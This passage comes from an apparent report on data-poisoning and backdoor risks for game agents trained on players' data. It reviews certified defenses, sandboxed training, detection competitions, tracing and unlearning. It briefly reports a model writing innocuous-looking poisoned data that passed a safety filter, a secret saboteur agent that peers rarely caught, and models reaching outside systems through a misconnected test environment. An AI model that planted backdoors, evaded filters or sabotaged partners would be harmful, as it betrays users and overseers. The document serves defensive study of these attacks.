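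Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, a minimum for the total reward of an episode. Their method first works out which actions an attacker could force at each step. Suppose 30 models vote to continue building, 15 to wait and 5 to leave. An attacker with eight groups could switch eight votes from building to waiting, which would then win by 23 votes to 22. The attacker couldn't force the agent to leave, because leaving would get at most 13 votes. The method then follows both possible actions, repeats the calculation in each resulting situation, and continues until it has a tree of every episode the attacker could cause. The lowest total reward in the tree is the guaranteed minimum.

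The tree can double in size with every close vote, so Wu and colleagues had to stop after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The method also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true of a game with a human partner. For the studio's helper, COPA could provide guarantees for single actions but not for a whole session with Ana.

### Training with noise

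A newer method, described in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), avoids that tree. It uses differential privacy, which was developed to stop a model from revealing whose data it learned from, and which works by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the model. Training limits how far any one trajectory can move the agent's weights and adds random noise to each update, so changing a few trajectories can change the likely outcome of training only slightly.

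The researchers train 50 copies with different random noise. The copies' votes provide a guarantee for single actions, as in COPA, but each copy can draw on the whole dataset. A second guarantee covers the agent's average total reward. If clean training gives an average of J, then training on poisoned data gives at least

e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

where b is the highest possible total, δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε measures how much the attack could shift the outcome. More changed trajectories mean a larger ε, and more noise means a smaller one. If J is 16 and ε is 0.5, the minimum is about 9.7, ignoring the very small δ term.

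This guarantee applies to games with chance events and to actions that vary continuously, such as steering. But it covers only the average over many episodes, so any single episode can fall below the minimum. Both guarantees also hold only with high probability, because the researchers estimate them from a limited number of copies and test games.

Liu and colleagues ran COPA in the same setting and compared the two with similar rewards. The last column gives the number of corrupted trajectories that couldn't change an action, averaged over the steps of the game:

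| Game | Training | Mean reward | Corrupted trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | With noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | With noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |

The noise gave a large advantage in Freeway and a small one in Breakout. Adding more noise in Breakout raised the tolerated number to 16.9 but cut the reward to 268.4.

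The paper's best-known comparison makes the improvement look much bigger. In that comparison, the new method limits the loss of reward to 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The two percentages appear to refer to datasets of very different sizes. In Freeway, 7.17% of Liu and colleagues' 976 trajectories is about 70, while 0.008% of the 121,892 trajectories in COPA's original dataset is about 10. The new method therefore tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories by count, while the ratio of the percentages is about 900.

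A guarantee that the reward won't fall by more than half also permits a great deal of harm. For example, a helper that abandoned its partner at every drawbridge would easily meet it. A guarantee about average reward in normal play doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since the trigger may never appear there. The guarantees for single actions are more useful to a studio that fears one particular failure chosen by an attacker.

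Both methods assume that the agent learns from a fixed log, so they don't cover an agent that learns live with the public, where a hostile partner can react to what the agent does. Guarantees for whole trajectories are also missing for a related problem, in which an attacker tampers with what a trained agent observes. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists such guarantees as future work and points out that disturbances too small to matter at any one step can add up to a large drift over a long task.

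Because voting requires many models, a studio might use it only for actions that could do serious damage, such as demolishing a bridge or giving away a partner's tools. One model trained on all the data would control the helper. Before any such action, 50 smaller models, each trained on a separate group of players, would vote on whether to allow it, and the helper would go ahead only if the vote passed by a wide enough margin. An attacker with a few accounts could still make the helper clumsy, but would need to poison the data from many more groups to make it demolish the bridge.

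## Using private environments and opening them in stages

A studio that doesn't want to rely on screening can keep the public's play out of its training data. It can use a private environment, which is a copy of the world where only vetted people or programs act, or it can leave its game open and not train on the logs. The table compares five such designs and lists what could let the public affect training again in each.

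| Design | Demonstrating | Rating | Acting as partner or opponent | Writing chat or help text | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy of the public world | Imported player sessions | Imported player ratings | Replays of old sessions | Old messages in the copy | Players' levels in the copy |
| Self-play | Closed | Closed if code scores the result | Closed | Players' text that the agents read | Training in players' levels |
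| Simulated users | A model trained on players' sessions | A model trained on players' ratings | A model trained on players' sessions | A model trained on players' chat | Training in players' levels |
| Vetted experts | Closed | Closed | Closed | Players' text that the experts or agent read | Training in players' levels |
| Public world, logs unused | Closed | Ratings that decide which version to keep | Closed | Agent memories that later enter training | Training in copies of players' levels |

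Simulator code written by outsiders can undermine any of the five.

### How outside material gets into a closed world

An offline copy of the building game runs on the studio's own servers, with no live players connected. A complete copy includes Chidi's levels and any notice an attacker has already put up, but it still offers some protection because the attacker can no longer change the notice or see whether it worked. An empty map offers more protection if staff add only levels they have checked.

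Players can also influence a private environment through old logs. According to Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*, Anthropic tested its Claude models on trading in EVE Online using a simulator that replayed players' past buy and sell orders. This let the models trade without disturbing the real economy. Claude Fable 5 earned an average return of 43% over nine simulated two-week periods, compared with about 4% for the older Opus 4.6. This was an evaluation, but if a developer trained an agent this way, players' old orders would affect which trades earned a reward. A fixed record also can't react to the agent, so a strategy that works on it may fail with live traders.

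Self-play needs no player logs. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from self-play without human data, and Moufarek and Bolton write that it surpassed every previous version. A program can easily check who won a game of Go, but in a building game it has no such test for much of what people ask for. If a studio used players' ratings instead, players could again poison the training. Two copies of the helper would also have to invent the instructions they give each other.

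A language model could play Ana's part, giving the instructions, changing its mind and rating the result. The attacker with 50 accounts in the earlier example supplied 10% of the sessions, but a single model that plays every user takes part in all of them. That model could have a backdoor from its supplier, or bad habits from players' chat if the studio trained it on that chat for realism. A filter might miss the problem. Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude wrote training data that passed a safety filter and made a second model misbehave. Claude was told to do this and had full access to the filter, so the result shows what is possible, not what a normal simulated user would do. The studio can limit the damage by dividing the users among several unrelated models and comparing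 what the helper learns from each.

Simulated players can be expensive. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four agents that finished the game in 27.23 hours and cost $810 or $1,620, depending on which of Google's prices applies. That is about $7 or $15 per agent per hour. At those rates, simulating one partner for 10,000 sessions of 20 minutes would cost roughly $25,000 or $50,000. A simpler partner that only gives instructions would probably cost much less.

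The Minecraft world was a sandbox with no human players, but the agents still controlled their characters through Mineflayer, an open-source library. Developers often depend on such code without reading it. Ian Langworth built SpaceMolt, an online game for AI agents, entirely with an AI coding tool, and says he hasn't read any of its 59,000 lines of source code. A studio that trained an agent in such a game couldn't rely on the game's developer to know whether the code contained a backdoor like those in the simulator experiments.

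Vetted experts can still demonstrate, rate and build, and the studio knows who they are. The studio can also get more from a small group by reusing what they provide. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices told a model what they liked to read, and AI agents then traded books for them. *Project Swap* re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. If a studio reused its experts' sessions this way, a false statement from one expert would recur in every run.

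If the studio leaves the game open and never trains on the logs, players can mislead the helper during a session but can't change its weights. However, developers can easily start training on player data without noticing. Suppose the studio releases eight versions of the helper and keeps the one players rate highest. That choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, as much as three yes-or-no answers. Attackers could rig the ratings to make the studio keep a bad version, but they couldn't add a backdoor that none of the eight had. But if the studio makes eight variants of the winner every week and repeats the vote, the ratings gradually become a training signal.

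The studio also has to test that its private environment is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models got into outside systems because a supposedly offline test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A connection like that could also let outside text in.

### The plan for EVE Online

Google DeepMind plans to introduce agents to a game's players in stages. In May 2026, IceNews' *Google DeepMind invests in Icelandic gaming studio for AI research* (2026) reported that it had taken a minority stake in Fenris Creations, the maker of EVE Online, formerly called CCP Games. In August, Moufarek and Bolton set out the order in which the research would proceed:

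| Stage | World | People present | Routes that training there could open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An offline copy of EVE Online | No live players | Any that imported player records or content reopen |
| Next | EVE Frontier, a newer game in the same universe | Yes, alongside agents | Potentially all five |
| Possibly later | The live EVE Online and EVE Vanguard, a first-person shooter | The general public | Potentially all five |

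The last column is an inference, since the post doesn't say what data the agents will learn from at each stage.

Moufarek and Bolton call the offline copy "a safe sandbox, separate from live players" and don't mention poisoning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio* likewise says the research leaves the live server untouched, and heise's *"Eve Online": Google DeepMind to use Sci-Fi game as research environment* adds that players needn't fear interference from AI. The separation therefore protects the players from the agents. It would also stop live players from poisoning the agents, but researchers could still import years of player records without breaking any promise to the players.

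DeepMind may intend to start with a private environment. According to Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online*, it will first study "player behavior on isolated servers", and IceNews describes the plan in similar words. "Player behavior" could mean records of real players, in which case anyone who played EVE Online in the relevant years could have influenced the data. It could also mean that researchers will play on the isolated servers themselves, without the public.

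Players' writing already reaches a Google model through Aura Guidance, a live help system, though Moufarek and Bolton don't claim that the writing is used to train one. If an agent consulted Aura Guidance while training offline, it would bring players' text into the sandbox.

Moving to EVE Frontier would be a much bigger step than an ordinary change of game. It has programmable structures called Smart Assemblies, and Moufarek and Bolton value it because the rules of the world can change. If players write the programs, they can influence the game's mechanics as well as its scenery. DeepMind also wants to create systems that learn continuously from experience. The guarantees for training on fixed logs wouldn't cover an agent that learned this way from live partners.

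Developers also shouldn't count on agents to notice a hostile partner. In another part of Anthropic's EVE research, four Claude agents worked together in EVE Frontier, one of them with secret orders to sabotage the mission. The other three almost never identified the saboteur.

EVE Frontier is unfinished. Fenris says the game will enter open beta and then launch fully in 2027, in a statement reproduced in The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026). The company cut nine jobs from the game's team in early November 2026, and at the end of the month it announced about 25 more in Reykjavík, across its games. A smaller staff will probably have less time to review what players build.

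For the last stage, Moufarek and Bolton say only that DeepMind would consider the live games once the agents' capabilities are mature. This is a sensible way to protect players from clumsy agents, but a very capable agent can still have a backdoor, so a studio worried about poisoning would need further conditions.

### Encultured AI and the shortage of data

In 2022, a start-up called Encultured AI announced a video game in which researchers could test how well AI systems cooperate with people. The company had first considered paying people to take part. It then compared several services that people might want for their own sake, such as healthcare and tutoring, and chose a game partly because players would be a good source of data. The founders argued that an experimental AI that ruined the game for players probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world.

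Some readers of the announcement objected to mixing experimental AI with the public. One pointed out that ordinary players would not try to hide from the AI that it was in a game, so its good behaviour there might prove little. A highly capable AI might also trick the players. The same reader thought tighter controls and a few expert players would be safer, but added that "this makes getting enough training data hard." Another reader saw value in the project only if the company used well-vetted models under careful surveillance.

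These readers worried about what an AI might do to people. Tighter access would also keep out most poisoners, but it would make data just as scarce. Suppose ten experts play the building game in pairs for ten hours a week each. They would record 150 sessions a week, each 20 minutes long, and need about 67 weeks to produce the studio's 10,000. Each expert would take part in a fifth of the sessions, twice the share of the attacker with 50 accounts. A smaller group therefore makes an attack less likely but lets each insider corrupt a larger share of the data.

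Encultured seems to have turned to healthcare within about two years, so nobody learned from its game which of these problems was worse. One reader had advised the company to help existing studios build AI for their games, much as DeepMind now plans to do with Fenris, instead of making its own.

### What an agent loses without the public

In a contest between two players where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent may not need to know how the public plays. Some policy π guarantees an average reward of at least

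v = max_π min_μ R(π, μ)

where μ is the opponent's policy and R is the agent's average reward. Against this policy, an unfamiliar opponent can do no better than the best one. If self-play found it exactly, strangers could not exploit the agent. Real networks only approximate it, and the simulated stick figures that lost to opponents lying on the ground show how large the gap can be.

In a cooperative game, a policy that works perfectly with copies of itself can fail with people. Suppose the helper and its partner must start a bridge from the same bank, and neither can see where the other is going. The chance that they match is

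Σ h(i) p(i)

where h(i) is the probability that the helper chooses bank i and p(i) is the share of people who choose it. Two copies trained together may settle on the east bank and match every time. If only 55% of people start there, the same helper matches its human partner 55% of the time. Even if the partner were visible, training with copies that always go east would give the helper little reason to look.

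In LIGHT, players' messages had an advantage over crowdworkers' messages, which is some evidence of this loss for conversation, but not for movement or building.

*Project Swap* suggests that some of what a helper lacks is information about its current partner, which it could get by asking a question during the session, without the studio needing to train on the answer. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The markets where these agents traded fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented, and much less because they traded badly. The result is only indirect evidence, because Anthropic hadn't trained the agents in a closed world for the purpose.

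Insiders can also give a misleading picture of how the public will behave. When a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, employees immediately tried to make it misbehave, and Anthropic called them "not entirely typical customers." Such people can help find weaknesses, but a studio also needs testers who make ordinary requests, such as asking for a bridge.

### Conditions for moving to the next stage

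Meeting the public and learning from the public are separate risks, so the studio should allow them at different times. It should also write down the conditions before it sees any results, since a studio with a launch date will be tempted to relax them. The numbers below are examples for the building game:

| Stage | Who plays with the helper | New training data | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
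| Closed copy | Contractors and simulated users | Their sessions | Staff have listed all player-made content and outside code in the copy, checked it, and tested the network for outside connections |
| Invited players | 600 players, one session each | None | Task success is within 5 percentage points of the rate with contractors, and no harmful action occurs |
| Public test | Anyone | None | The studio has rehearsed a poisoning attack and can trace every session to the agents trained on it |
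| Public data | Anyone | A limited number of public sessions | Tests show no new harmful behaviour before each increase |

The invited players should resemble the public as closely as possible. If about 80% of sessions succeed and the studio also has 600 sessions with contractors, chance alone can easily produce a 4.5-percentage-point difference between the groups. A limit much stricter than 5 points would need more sessions.

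After 600 sessions without a harmful action, the studio can be reasonably confident only that such actions occur in fewer than 0.5% of sessions. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. In a game with 100,000 sessions a week, up to 500 could still be harmful. The calculation also assumes that the invited players behave like the later public. It doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger none of them produces, or an attacker who waits until the game opens.

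Before using any public sessions, the studio can rehearse an attack with a harmless cue to estimate how many poisoned sessions a backdoor needs. Suppose 80 have almost no effect and 100 work nearly every time, as in the tool-use experiment. The studio might then admit 40 public sessions, so that the attack would probably fail even if all 40 came from one attacker. This limit has to apply to the whole training set. If the studio admitted 40 new sessions every month and kept the old ones, an attacker could have 120 in the data by the third month. A different attack might also need far fewer poisoned sessions, since three poisoned episodes were enough in the robot-arm experiment.

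Forty sessions will hardly improve the helper, but they let the studio try out its screening and record-keeping on real public data while a mistake is still unlikely to do much damage. To use more sessions, the studio has to rely on account limits, screening and tests of the finished agent, and raise the number only as fast as those checks justify.

The studio should also open one route at a time, so that it is more likely to find the cause if the helper's behaviour changes. It could start with demonstrations from long-standing accounts in contractor-built levels, then add ratings, then player-built levels without scripts, and finally scripted ones.

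## Checking the trained agent and removing a poisoner's influence

A studio that trains agents on public data has to test each one, and a high task success rate is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Honest players entered the flooded mine in only 20 of their 9,000 sessions, so a test of 1,000 ordinary sessions would include about two visits. If the helper abandoned its partner both times, its success rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves the result of such a test by more than one point. Some harm, such as giving away the group's tools after finishing the bridge, doesn't lower the success rate.

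### Tests before release

Testers can load saved games that begin in rare situations instead of waiting for the helper to reach them. They can use the studio's table of honest steps for each area, object and instruction to choose where to start. Twenty runs in each of 300 situations, or 6,000 in total, would almost certainly expose a failure that occurs in half of a situation's runs, but would have about a 12% chance of missing one that occurs in a tenth of them. Testers should count harmful actions as well as finished tasks in each run.

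The studio can also train a reference agent only on contractors' sessions, show both agents the same situation s, and measure how much their choices differ:

D(s) = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π_ref(a | s)|

The sum covers every possible action a, π is the helper's policy, and π_ref is the reference agent's. Suppose the helper has a 70% chance of walking away from a drawbridge and a 30% chance of laying a plank, while the reference agent's chances are 5% and 95%. D is then 0.65, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

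D can be large without poisoning, because the helper should have learned things from the public that the contractors never showed it. Two agents trained on the same data also differ a little by chance, so the studio needs to measure that difference first. The most suspicious situations are those where D is large and a few accounts supplied most of the data. If both agents started from the same downloaded model, they may share a backdoor that D doesn't reveal.

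### Searching for triggers

Testers may never think of the situation that sets off a backdoor, so researchers have built programs that look for it. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, treat the search as a game against the suspect agent. Their program controls the opponent and looks for the sequence of T moves that costs the agent the most reward:

maximise E[−Σ γᵗ⁻¹ Rₜ]

where Rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, E means the average over repeated attempts, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later steps less weight. The program tries a move in a simulator, plays on to see how badly the agent does, and stores the result in a tree of possible moves. It divides its attempts between moves close to the most damaging one so far and moves chosen at random. Finally, it replays the best candidates to check that they reliably cause the failure. It never needs to see the agent's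 weights.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two simulated bodies that race an opponent and on a program that controls a simulated mobile network, all with known backdoors. They compared it with random moves and with *PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method that trains a second agent to provoke failures. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes:

| Suspect agent | Random moves | Trained second agent | Tree search |
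|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged racer | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid racer | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network controller, backdoor that nearly always responds | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network controller, backdoor that rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Ordinary play never set off any of these backdoors, and the tree search reported no triggers in clean agents. But in about a quarter of searches, it missed the backdoor that rarely responded, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no such search can cover every possibility.

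The method also finds only the kind of harm it scores. A helper that gives away tools after finishing the bridge loses no reward, so the search would not favor that sequence. The studio could add a penalty whenever tools change owner, but only if somebody has thought of that harm in advance. A partner in a building game can also type, dress up and build as well as move, so the number of possible triggers is enormous. A first step that takes less work is to insert each object, outfit or phrase that only a few accounts produced into some saved situations and see whether the helper's action probabilities jump.

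The studio can keep checking the agent for backdoors after release. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studied triggers that look like normal play in the Atari game Breakout. Existing methods for cleaning the agent's observations struggled with these triggers. But the network's internal activity differed when a trigger was present, so a detector trained on clean play could monitor for abnormal activity. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one simple game, and inventive players may also cause unusual activity in the network.

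### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of backdoor detection so far is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Its organisers trained clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes more computing power but was arguably the more successful approach.

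Four rounds of the competition used reinforcement-learning agents. In three of them, the triggers could occur in the simulated world itself, as a participant's would have to:

| World | Trigger | Agents | Detectors | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | An arrangement of lava squares | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | Colours on the walls | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | How other moving objects position themselves around the agent | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

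ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored agent as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are very good scores, but the averages leave out every detector that missed a performance threshold. They also don't measure the share of correct verdicts, which works out to about 87% in Colorful Memory and 90% in Safety Gymnasium. In Colorful Memory, 12 of the 17 detectors mistook the same backdoored agent for a clean one.

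The detectors were less accurate on agents that performed their tasks better. In Safety Gymnasium, their accuracy was about 93.9% for agents with a success rate below 98.5%, and 84.5% for the rest. A studio would release only its best agents, so the detectors' accuracy on those agents should be closer to the lower figure.

Suppose that one agent in a hundred has a backdoor, and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of backdoored agents and 90% of clean ones. Only about 8% of the agents it flags would have a backdoor. A clean result is more useful, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%.

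The studio may not reach even 90% on its own game. Detectors from one image-recognition round often did badly on models from another, and moving to a different type of AI took the teams a lot of work. Weight analysis works best with a reference set of similar models. Building that set for a new game would mean training many clean and backdoored helpers. The organisers explored groups of interacting agents only briefly. On language models, two teams scored a perfect 1.00 in a round with only 12 models, but detectors scored below 0.6 in a later round on models trained to follow instructions. A helper built on a language model may therefore be much harder to check than the agents in the table.

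An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone attacked. Reese and colleagues found "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop by themselves when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses just like a planted backdoor, so they need fixing, but the studio shouldn't ban a player because of them.

### Responding to a suspected attack

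Suppose that a player reports the helper for giving away tools beside a notice, and staff can reproduce it. The order of the response matters, because some evidence disappears quickly:

1. Stop adding sessions to every training set. The game itself can stay open.
2. Preserve the logs, datasets and saved models, suspend automatic deletion, and copy the level before its builder can change it.
3. Replace the helper with an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights, that ignores the notice.
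4. Find out which sessions taught the behaviour and who shaped them.
5. Retrain without those sessions.
6. Run all the release tests again, including those that have nothing to do with the notice.

The checkpoint that replaces the helper may be a bad place to restart training. Backdoors can appear abruptly, as in the tool-use experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, so a checkpoint that had learned from almost enough poison would pass the test and might fail again after a little more. For retraining, the studio should go back to a checkpoint from before the first suspect session, and it can identify that checkpoint only from its records:

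| Record | What the studio can find with it |
|---|---|
| Contributor | Every session that an account played in, rated or built the level for, and other accounts with the same phone number or payment card |
| Session | What everyone did and wrote, and which version of the level they saw |
| Software version | Whether a mod, a modified copy of the game or an ordinary bug explains the log |
| Filter decision | The score that let a session through, and other sessions that passed for the same reason |
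| Training run | The exact list of sessions and their weighting, the starting checkpoint, the settings and the random starting point |

Each session needs an identifier that appears in all five. Staff can test the system by picking a session at random and trying to list every agent that learned from it, directly or indirectly. The indirect cases are easy to miss. If the bad helper played with the public and those sessions trained a newer agent, deleting the attacker's sessions from the dataset would leave the helper's own bad examples in it.

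### Finding the account by halving

Suppose that one of 1,000 contributing accounts caused the behaviour, and that the behaviour returns whenever the studio retrains on all the data. The studio removes the data from 500 accounts and retrains. The culprit is among those 500 if the behaviour disappears, and among the rest if it doesn't. The studio then restores the accounts it has cleared and repeats the test on half of the remaining suspects. Each run roughly halves the number of suspects, so ten runs are enough to find the culprit.

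This fails if five accounts each supplied enough poison to cause the behaviour on their own. Removing 500 accounts at random would take out all five only about 3% of the time. Usually the behaviour remains, so the studio wrongly clears all 500 removed accounts, including any culprits among them. Once it restores a culprit's data, the behaviour appears in every later run whatever else the studio removes, and the search ends at an account that may well be innocent.

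The studio can instead train on trusted data plus half of the suspects' sessions, then repeat the split on whichever half reproduces the behaviour. This finds one culprit in about ten runs. The studio must then remove that account and start again, so finding five culprits takes about 50 runs. The method fails when the accounts work only in combination. If 50 accounts supplied two poisoned sessions each and the backdoor needs all 100, neither half will reproduce it.

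Pallakonda and colleagues found that the same data can produce a backdoor in one training run and not in another, so either search can also go wrong by chance. If each run gives the right answer 95% of the time, all ten runs are right only 60% of the time. Training three agents at each step and using the majority result raises this to 93%, but takes 30 runs.

### Tracing poison without retraining

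Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to identify suspects. One approach uses the gradient, the list of changes to the weights that an example calls for during training. If a session pushed the weights in the same direction as an example of the bad behaviour would, it probably contributed to that behaviour. *UTrace* (2024) describes an earlier method that adds up this agreement over the course of training:

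influence = Σ ηₜ (gₜ · bₜ)

where gₜ is the session's gradient at checkpoint t, bₜ is the gradient for the bad behaviour, and ηₜ is the weight given to that checkpoint. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a network with just two weights, suppose the bad behaviour calls for changes of (1, −2). Ben's session called for (2, −1), which gives 2 + 2 = 4. Ana's called for (1, 1), which gives 1 − 2 = −1. The studio would investigate Ben first.

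*UTrace* traces poison to users rather than single examples, and it doesn't need their data if the developer stored the gradients during training. That would suit a studio that deletes recordings to protect players' privacy, but the gradients can take a lot of storage. One gradient for a network of 100 million weights takes about 0.4 gigabytes, so keeping ten for each of 1,000 contributors takes about 4 terabytes.

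A similar system exists for federated learning, in which each participant's device trains the model and sends back only the changes. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), the server stores those changes at certain points, then uses them to trace the malicious participants from one wrong output discovered after release. In the paper's tests, two earlier methods for tracing single examples did less well when the training data were unbalanced. This is a problem for games, where an attacker is likely to choose a place with little honest play. A high tracing score is therefore only a reason to retrain the agent without that account's data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

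### Whether unlearning removes the poison

Machine unlearning is meant to change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. If it worked reliably, the studio could skip most of the retraining, but so far it doesn't. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concluded that current methods are not "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) was less negative about unlearning in image classifiers, but found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting, even when the developer had identified the poisoned data. When the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's normal accuracy.

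More recent work gives little reason to change that view. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that slightly altered inputs can reveal differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one even when all the data were clean. Reese and colleagues likewise call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. They score repairs by

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

where A is the attack success rate, C is accuracy on normal inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. Suppose a repair cuts the helper's attack success rate from 90% to 9% and its task success rate from 80% to 76%. The fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which looks respectable, yet the helper still gives away the tools in one test out of eleven.

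Retraining removes only the poison the studio has found. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that any unidentified poison will put the backdoor back into the new model, so they designed an unlearning method for cases where the developer knows only some of the poisoned examples. It reduced normal accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. If the method also worked on game agents, it could help a studio that has found three of an attacker's five accounts, but the studio would still have to test whether the backdoor was gone.

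Attackers can also exploit the removal of data. In *Hidden Poison*, an attacker adds poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model seems fine. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples, which activates the poison. Players of a game with an opt-out like Medal's could make the same request. A studio should therefore repeat its release tests after honouring deletion requests, not just after investigating an attack. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes another attack, in which users submit data designed to make removing it later slow and computationally demanding.

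### The cost of retraining and repair

Suppose one full training run costs $50,000. Restarting from a checkpoint three-quarters of the way through costs $12,500, and this works if all the poison arrived after that checkpoint. If the studio trains 50 voting models on separate groups of players and the attacker's data reached only one group, retraining that model costs about $1,000. Finding the culprit can cost far more, since a halving search that takes ten full runs costs $500,000. The studio would want to run the search on a smaller agent, after checking that it learns the same bad behaviour.

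If unlearning costs $2,500 and works with probability p, the expected bill, including a full retrain whenever it fails, is

$2,500 + (1 − p) × $50,000

This is below $50,000 whenever p is more than 5%, so unlearning looks worth trying even if it usually fails, as long as the studio can tell when it has failed. A helper that now ignores the original notice may still obey one with slightly different wording, and the studio would then release the helper believing it had saved $47,500.

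Blocking the behaviour while the agent runs is another partial repair. When Chen and colleagues' program recognised a known trigger, it simulated alternative actions and chose the best. The humanoid's win rate under attack rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for an agent without a backdoor. But each corrected action took about 2,000 simulated steps, and the studio's helper has a tenth of a second to act, with a human partner whom no simulator predicts well. A rule that the helper may never hand over a partner's tools without asking would need less computation and would protect players while the studio retrains.
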